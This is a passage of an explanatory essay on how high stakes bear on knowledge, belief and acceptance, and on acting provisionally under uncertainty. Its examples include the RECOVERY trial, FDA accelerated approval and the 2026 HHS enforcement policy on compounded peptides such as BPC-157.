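Each figure is for 100 people. In the second row, it was Peter who remembered visiting the bank, and the partner asked whether the claim that he knew it would be open still stood. The third row leaves out the roughly 12% of people in that experiment who thought from the start that one old visit wasn't enough for knowledge.

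Shurakov sees these results as a serious challenge to the traditional view that stakes have no effect on knowledge. They also fit poorly with Fantl and McGrath's view that the stakes that matter are those of the person who is supposed to know, because Peter had no more at stake after the call than before it. People may have been projecting their own worry onto him. If not, the results fit contextualism better, or the relativist view that the truth of "Peter knows" depends on who is assessing it.

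But people who don't stand by a claim haven't necessarily decided it was false, as Shurakov acknowledges. The philosopher Keith Lehrer suggested that when a lot depends on something, we should be cautious about giving our word for it, even if we do know it. A person whose partner is about to rely on "I know it'll be open" has good reason to take the words back, even while still knowing that it will be. The experiment would be better evidence of a change in knowledge if participants had also been asked whether they had been wrong to say "I know" before the call.

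### Accepting a claim without believing it

Both the surgeon and the people in Shurakov's experiment may have kept their beliefs but stopped relying on them. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each described this possibility in 1992 by distinguishing belief from acceptance. In Cohen's account, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up, which we can't do at will. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when we decide what to do or think, whether or not we feel that it is true, and we can choose to do this.

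A defence lawyer may be fairly sure her client is guilty. In court she accepts his innocence as a premise and builds her questions and closing speech on it. She isn't deceiving herself, and if her sister asked whether to lend the client money, she would answer according to what she believes.

Bratman stresses that what we accept depends on what we are doing, while our beliefs normally stay the same. He imagines someone who thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be in good condition. This person sits on the chair without checking it but checks the ladder before climbing it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. Similarly, a family planning a new house may accept, when budgeting, that every cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate. They don't believe this, but if they budgeted for the most likely figure, they might run out of money before the roof is on.

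A surgeon may take the same precautions against infected blood with every patient, although she believes that very few of them carry a dangerous virus. She accepts that each patient is infected, meaning she acts as if it were true, without believing it. Before removing a kidney, she may believe she knows which one to take out but not accept this until she has checked the chart.

Acceptance also explains the bank story well. When the cheque is important, Bob can still believe, and perhaps know, that the bank will be open on Saturday, but he should stop taking it for granted and join the queue.

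Separating confidence from acceptance also helps settle the disagreement between Rudner and Jeffrey. Rudner is right that whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Jeffrey is right that nobody can accept one on behalf of everybody who might use it. A doctor and a vet can both be 99% sure that a vaccine contains no live virus, yet the doctor can refuse to accept that it is safe for children while the vet accepts that it is safe for monkeys. Jeffrey would have them calculate the expected result of each option instead of accepting anything, but people can't do that every time they sit on a chair. Treating a claim as true saves effort, and does no harm as long as we notice when a mistake would be more serious, as when we climb a ladder instead of sitting on a chair.

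### What difference it makes in practice

Suppose two people read the same reports about a herbal tea and are both 98% confident that it won't harm the liver. One is a healthy man who wants it for a cold, and the other is a woman who has had a liver transplant. Let the comfort of the tea be worth 1 to each of them, and let liver damage be worth −20 to him and −500 to her. The expected value of drinking it is 0.98 − 0.4, or about 0.6, for him and 0.98 − 10, or about −9, for her, so he should drink it and she shouldn't.

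Evidentialists, Rudner, and Fantl and McGrath would all agree with that advice, but they would describe the woman differently. An evidentialist would say that she has as much reason as the man to think the tea is safe, but more reason to avoid it. Rudner would say that the evidence isn't strong enough for her to accept that it is safe. Fantl and McGrath would say that he may know it is safe but that she doesn't.

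The woman can't use Fantl and McGrath's view to decide whether to drink the tea. On their argument, she lacks the knowledge only if it is irrational for her to rely on the claim, and to find that out she first has to compare the possible gain with the possible harm. The philosophical dispute therefore doesn't affect the decision of someone who is choosing alone, has a reasonable credence, and knows what is at stake.

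Whether high stakes change belief or only action matters more when one person tells another what to think. If Fantl and McGrath are right, the man can truthfully say "I know this tea is safe", but the woman would be wrong to say the same of herself, although neither has learned anything new. Anyone who hears "we know it's safe" would then have to ask how much the speaker had at stake. If evidentialists are right, she can adopt his confidence unchanged but has to use her own threshold for acting on it. If Rudner is right, a health agency that has to print either "safe" or "not safe" on the packet should consider its most vulnerable readers, though this would frighten some healthy people away from a harmless drink.

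Jeffrey's advice to report the probability avoids most of these problems, and people on every side could follow it. The man who says the tea is safe could say instead that a few dozen people he knows have drunk it without trouble, and that he wouldn't mind much if he were wrong. An agency could print what it knows about the risk, with a separate warning for people with liver disease.

The views also lead to different criticisms of people who act badly. An evidentialist can say that a doctor who prescribes an untested drug had a reasonable belief but took an unreasonable risk. Fantl and McGrath would have to add that she lacked knowledge she would have had if her patient had been less ill. The evidentialist's criticism seems more useful because it identifies the mistake she needs to correct. She would need to look at the evidence again if she had overestimated how often such drugs work, or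 think harder about the patient if she had ignored the harm a mistake could do.

None of these philosophers thinks that high stakes make a claim more likely to be true. Fantl and McGrath say that high stakes are not by themselves evidence either way. A patient with an untreatable cancer may have excellent reason to try a drug that has a 2% chance of working, but her need for it doesn't raise that chance to 3%. Likewise, a parent who reads that a vaccine might cause a terrible illness has good reason to find out how likely that is, but the severity of the illness doesn't make it more likely.

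## How to act provisionally, and whether it stays provisional

Acting provisionally means acting on an unverified claim in a limited way, with a stated plan for finding out whether to stop. Someone who accepts a claim without believing it is free to drop it later, but many people who say they are only trying something for now have no such plan and are still doing it years later.

### What makes an action provisional

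Suppose a parent wants to try a herbal tea for her baby's colic. She can keep the trial small by giving the baby a little tea and not recommending it to her neighbours. She can also check that the step is reversible, because she can stop the tea if it only makes the baby sleepy, but she can't undo damage to his liver.

She also needs to decide in advance what would make her stop. She might write down that she will give up the tea if the baby gets a rash, or if he still cries for more than two hours a day after two weeks. If she chooses the standard after seeing what happens, almost any result can look encouraging. The rule should cover lack of benefit as well as harm, because people feel no urgency to stop a remedy that is merely useless.

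Her rule will mislead her if she has nothing to compare the tea with, so she could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to give it that day, and note how long the baby cries. She should also set a date to review the notes, because otherwise she will probably carry on from habit. She should tell her neighbour "We're trying this tea and don't know yet if it does anything" rather than "this tea cured him", which would overstate the evidence.

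Not every case allows all of this. A patient who takes oseltamivir once for avian flu has nothing to compare his outcome with, but his hospital can compare many such patients. People most often leave out the comparison, and without one the stopping rule and the review date do little good.

### Keeping the option to stop

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why reversibility matters in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone.

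Suppose a dam would bring a gain of 4 a year if the valley is worth little in its natural state, and a loss of 3 a year if the valley is worth a lot. The two cases are equally likely, and surveyors will know which is true after one year. For simplicity, the decision covers only two years. The expected gain from having the dam is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in each year.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
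|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, and remove the dam if it was a mistake | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Build now, with no way to remove the dam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then build only if the valley is worth little | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If engineers can remove the dam, building now is best. If they can't, waiting is better, even though the dam has a positive expected result in both years. Without the surveyors' answer, waiting would be worth only 0.5, so the chance to learn before committing adds 1.5. Arrow and Fisher called this gain quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only expected results.

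In the example, the answer arrives whether or not anyone builds. With an untested remedy, people often learn nothing by waiting, because somebody has to use it to find out whether it works. Suppose engineers could learn the valley's value only by building, but could start with a permanent dam a tenth of the size. The small dam brings 0.05 in the first year. In the second, they gain 4 by building the full dam if the news is good, and lose 0.3 if it is bad. At even odds, the expected total is 0.05 + 2 − 0.15 = 1.9, nearly twice the result of building the full dam at once. The formula for the value of information gives the most that an answer could be worth, and a small trial is often the way to get one with the least loss.

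Doing nothing can be irreversible too, as it would be for the patient with avian flu. In such cases the argument favours treating people now, as long as somebody keeps track of what happens to them.

### Two responses to Covid

In March 2020 a French team led by Philippe Gautret and Didier Raoult reported that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, seemed to clear the Covid virus. After six days, nose swabs found no virus in 14 of 20 treated patients (70%) and two of 16 untreated patients (12.5%). The researchers had left out six patients who started the drug, three of whom went into intensive care and one of whom died. Counting all six as failures still gives 14 of 26 (54%), well above 12.5%. The bigger problems were that the treated and untreated patients weren't comparable and that swabs don't show whether a drug saves lives. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

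Doctors had little else to offer, and hydroxychloroquine was cheap and familiar. On 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its emergency use for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Outside hospitals, doctors were already prescribing it. The CDC found that new prescriptions for it or the related drug chloroquine, by doctors in specialties that had seldom used either, rose from 1,143 in February to 75,569 in March.

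In Britain, a team at Oxford started the RECOVERY trial, which enrolled its first patient on 19 March. Hospital doctors could enter almost any patient with Covid. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs, including hydroxychloroquine. The researchers kept the forms short and asked mainly whether the patient was alive after 28 days, so that overworked staff could take part.

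On 5 June the team announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. In the final figures, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients assigned to it died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 assigned to usual care. The data were compatible with anything from 3% fewer deaths to 23% more, which rules out a large benefit. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug on 15 June.

On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the steroid and 41.4% without it, so it prevented about one death for every eight patients treated. Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with it and 14.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no reason to treat them. The World Health Organization had been advising against routine steroids for Covid, so doctors who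 followed expert opinion would have withheld a drug that worked. Giving it to everybody would not have shown doctors that only some patients were benefiting.

Both countries acted without good evidence, and in both many patients received untested drugs within weeks. The US authorisation was provisional in that the FDA could revoke it, and it later did, relying partly on the British result. But the authorisation included no way to find out whether hydroxychloroquine worked. Patients in RECOVERY lost little by taking part, and those in the comparison group did no worse for not receiving the drug.

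Britain had advantages that few decision makers share, including a national health service and many patients with the same illness at the same time. A doctor with three cases of a rare disease can't run a trial like RECOVERY. But when many people will try the same remedy anyway, deciding by chance who gets it first takes little extra effort.

### Why provisional steps harden

In 1992 the FDA began a formal programme for acting provisionally, called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The programme has brought some excellent drugs to patients early, including imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia.

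The confirmatory trials are often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those were past their planned completion date, one by nearly 12 years. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years. Companies had shown a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or better, for 43% of them, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some drugs had therefore moved from provisional to regular approval on the basis of another indirect measure.

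A treatment can stay on sale for years after a clear negative result. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on sale until 2023.

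The company had no reason to hurry, because each year of delay brings in more money while a drug is on sale. Patients who can get the drug by prescription also have little reason to join a trial where they may receive a placebo. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, which addresses this recruitment problem better than a promise to run one later.

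Doctors can be slow to give up a practice even when nobody is selling it. In 2001 a trial at one Belgian hospital found that keeping intensive care patients' blood sugar strictly within the normal range cut deaths, and hospitals began to adopt the practice. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that strict control increased deaths, with 27.5% of the strictly controlled patients dying within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others. Niven and colleagues (2015) examined records from 113 American intensive care units and found that strict control had become steadily more common after the first trial but did not become significantly less common after the second.

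This isn't inevitable. Doctors largely gave up the heart drugs after the CAST trial, and parents in many countries stopped laying babies on their fronts within a few years. In both cases the news was about deaths, and doctors had a simple instruction to follow. A practice that does no visible harm, or that somebody profits from, is likely to continue despite evidence against it. Anyone who calls a step provisional should therefore say when it will lapse unless someone renews it, so that it ends if nobody acts.

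### What people know about BPC-157

The United States is deciding how to regulate a group of unapproved peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. Some peptides, such as insulin, are well-tested medicines, but BPC-157 is not. *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that influencers promote BPC-157 for muscle injuries, gut problems and Covid, and that studies in mice suggest it helps muscles heal.

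There is very little human evidence on BPC-157. FDA reviewers counted about 80 people who had received it in all the human studies combined, according to *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* (Gounder, 2026). If the drug seriously harmed one user in 100, there would be a 45% chance that it seriously harmed none of those 80 people. A 2026 review of BPC-157 as a treatment for injuries found three human studies with 30 people in all.

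Most users of BPC-157 report that it helps. *HHS Draft Policy Eases Enforcement on 6 Compounded Peptides* (Grossi, 2026) describes an analysis of doctors' notes covering 1,039 people who had taken it. The notes recorded a response for only 354 of them, and 79% of those had improved. The share of all 1,039 who improved could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, depending on what happened to the other 685. About half of the users were also having other treatment, and nobody compared them with similar people who had not taken the peptide. Most sore muscles heal anyway, so these reports should only slightly raise a person's confidence that BPC-157 works.

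Reports of harm are also hard to interpret. Maxmen interviewed Dylan Meetze, who sprayed BPC-157 up his nose for three days, felt as if he were underwater, and had months of fatigue, anxiety and twitching. Others on Reddit describe panic attacks and blurred vision. These problems are common in people who take nothing, and expecting side effects can produce them, as it did with statins. Grossi counts ten serious reports about BPC-157 in the FDA's database since 2021, eight of them from 2026, but its use has also risen fast, from 4 new users in the doctors' notes in early 2020 to 134 in early 2026.

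Users also can't be sure what they took. Many buy vials online marked "for research use only". Gounder cites an analysis of about 6,400 peptide samples in which more than a third had a dose over 10% above or below the one on the label. An obesity specialist told Grossi's journal that some vials contain arsenic at up to ten times acceptable levels. A user who falls ill may be reacting to the peptide, to a contaminant or to neither.

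### The panel and the October policy

The dispute is about compounding, in which a pharmacist or doctor mixes a drug for an individual patient. American pharmacies may compound only from certain ingredients, and the FDA keeps a list of additional ones it allows. Before adding a substance, it weighs how well chemists have characterised it, its safety, its effectiveness, and its past use in pharmacies. This is a lower standard than approval, which requires clinical trials.

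In 2023 the FDA put BPC-157 and more than a dozen other peptides on a list of substances that pharmacies should not compound. It was worried about allergic reactions, kidney damage and tumour growth (Perrone, 2026, *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access*). The agency reconsidered seven peptides in 2026, and its scientists advised against all seven. They cited gaps in the data on what the substances are, whether they work and whether they are safe (Drug Topics, 2026).

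The FDA's outside advisers disagreed. On 23 July they voted 8–6, with one abstention, to recommend BPC-157, and over two days they backed six of the seven peptides. The vote on BPC-157 concerned ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, although much of the drug's popularity comes from its reputation for healing muscles (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). Weeks earlier the agency had appointed eight new members, and Gounder reports that six of them had ties to the wellness industry. That doesn't show that they were wrong, and people who prescribe peptides may know things that others don't, but the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides.

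The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, then planned a regulation to add the peptides to the list. Perrone, citing six people familiar with the discussions, reports that FDA officials warned that their scientists would not support a rule calling the peptides safe. HHS instead left the ban in place and chose not to enforce it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, who has described using BPC-157 himself, announced the policy on 30 October. Under HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), the department does not intend to act against small pharmacies or doctors who compound any of the six peptides.

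The policy has ten conditions. Each patient needs a prescription, and each product may contain only one active ingredient, so that doctors can tell which substance caused a side effect. The raw ingredient must have a certificate of purity and come from an FDA-registered factory. Pharmacies must report serious side effects. Several of these safeguards came from FDA staff who opposed the policy.

### The arguments for and against

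HHS's main argument is harm reduction. People are already injecting vials from unregulated foreign sellers, and a pharmacy offers them what the department calls "a more controlled alternative". The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, a trade group, adds that patients will come under a system that records serious side effects, according to NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026). In *Is BPC-157 Legal Now?*, Rennie (2026), a family doctor critical of much of the coverage, calls this a defensible public health position. Even Gounder agrees that a licensed pharmacy is better than a corner shop.

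Opponents reply that the policy makes unproven drugs look respectable. The advocacy group Public Citizen told NPR that all peptides should go through normal drug approval. Public Citizen (2026) had also warned the advisers that the name "BPC-157" covers inconsistent formulations, which may differ in safety. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, in *PSM files Citizen Petition with FDA to stop unsafe compounding* (2026), asks the FDA not to allow compounding of the peptides. It would rather the government prosecute illegal producers.

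Whether harm reduction works here depends on how many buyers of pharmacy vials would otherwise have bought from online sellers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the peptide does no good and that a year of vials does an average harm of 3 from an online seller and 1 from a pharmacy. Each user who switches to the pharmacy then reduces harm by 2, and each new user the policy attracts adds 1, so the policy helps if it attracts fewer than two new users for every one who switches. The policy looks better if the peptide has some benefit and worse if it promotes tumours.

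Nobody is measuring either number. Gounder reports that almost all users buy online. If so, many people could still switch to a compounding pharmacy. But in the doctors' notes, 36% of the 205 users with a known source already used one, about the same share as bought from unregulated sellers. People who tell their doctor are probably more cautious than other users, so the true share buying online may be closer to Gounder's figure.

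The two sides also disagree about what missing evidence means. For TB-500, HHS dismissed the FDA reviewers' safety concerns as "inferential rather than observed", and for KPV it attributed their conclusion to missing information. Those would be good responses if researchers had studied thousands of users and seen no harm, but hardly anyone has looked. HHS has a stronger case when it says the feared harms are unproven, but it has offered no new trial results to counter the concerns.

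So far the policy has changed less than the headlines suggested. The online prescribers Noom and Hims & Hers launched peptide products on 17 and 18 November. Rennie found none of the six peptides in either range, though Gounder reports that Hims & Hers plans to sell BPC-157. The president of one compounding company told NPR that small pharmacies could not meet the demand. The comment period ended on 13 November, and the Collaborative for Evidence-Based Medicines opposed the policy in a letter dated that day, according to Targeted News Service. State regulators will do much of the enforcement, and Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* raises the question of whether they have the capacity.

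### How provisional the policy is

HHS calls the policy interim, and it has some of the features of a provisional action.

| Feature | The October policy |
|---|---|
| Small scale | In part. Only small pharmacies and doctors may compound, and each patient needs a prescription, but there is no limit on the number of patients. |
| Reversibility | HHS can revise the policy at any time, and users can stop. Nobody could undo a tumour or kidney damage. |
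| A result that would stop it | Vague. HHS "may revisit" the policy after a safety signal or a quality problem, but it names no threshold, and lack of benefit isn't mentioned. |
| A comparison | None. |
| A review date | None. The policy lasts for each peptide until the FDA issues a final rule. |
| Honest wording | Good in the policy, where HHS states that the FDA has not reviewed the products. The sentence required on the label is only "This is a compounded drug product. Not for resale." |

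The lack of a date matters most for whether the policy becomes permanent. NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association, notes that HHS gave no timeframe. Grossi reports that such a rule can take 12 to 24 months to make. If the FDA's scientists still won't support one, the interim policy could last much longer, and by then pharmacies will have invested in production and patients will be used to taking the drugs.

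Safety reports alone can't make up for the missing comparison. They may reveal a rare and dramatic injury, as they did with thalidomide, but they won't show a modest rise in a common illness and can't show whether a peptide works. Gounder adds that HHS set no deadline for the reports and requires no test of the finished vial. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy made 753 people ill and killed 64.

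A comparison would not be hard to arrange. Suppose 60% of people with a certain muscle injury recover within a month anyway, and 80% would recover with BPC-157. A trial with about 210 patients, half given a placebo injection, would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The doctors' notes from a single database already cover nearly five times that many users, but researchers have learned almost nothing from them about whether the drug works.

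HHS could rightly object that some people who want the peptide would refuse a 50% chance of getting a placebo and go back to buying it online. But the department could keep the prescription route open and still ask a few large clinics to assign willing patients at random, or pay for a small trial itself. It could also let the policy lapse after two years for any peptide that nobody has begun to test.

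### The patient, the prescriber and the regulator

Suppose a man with a strained calf is offered BPC-157 and gives it a 15% chance of working, which is reasonable for a remedy with some evidence in mice. Healing a few weeks sooner is worth 10 to him, and the price and trouble of the injections count as a loss of 1 whether or not they work. He should try it on those figures, because the expected result is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Now add a one in 1,000 chance of a lasting injury that he would count as a loss of 2,000. This lowers the expected result by 2, to −1.5. Even if the risk is real, there is a 92% chance that none of the 80 people in the studies would have suffered the injury, so the studies can't show which sum is right.

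He would do better to rest his calf. Someone with ulcerative colitis who has tried every approved drug has more to gain and might reasonably decide differently. Either of them may have a right to choose, but that right is not evidence that the peptide works. If they are determined to use it, a vial from a pharmacy is a better choice than one from an online seller.

A prescriber has to think about all the patients who will ask her for the drug. She can tell each of them plainly that almost nobody has studied it in people, and refuse to combine it with other new treatments. She can also agree on a stopping date with each patient who takes it, and record how every patient does, including those who decline it. For a chronic condition, she could arrange an n-of-1 trial. If her clinic earns money from each vial, she should be especially wary of her own impression that patients do well on the drug.

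A regulator's choice affects whether anyone will ever find out if a drug works. Once the drug is easy to get, patients have less reason to join a trial, and a pharmacy that can already sell it has no reason to pay for one. HHS may have been right that a tolerated pharmacy trade is safer than an illegal online one. It had much less excuse for leaving out a comparison and an end date, which would have cost little relative to the size of the market. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the advisers are due to consider five more peptides in February. HHS could set both conditions before any of those reach pharmacies.
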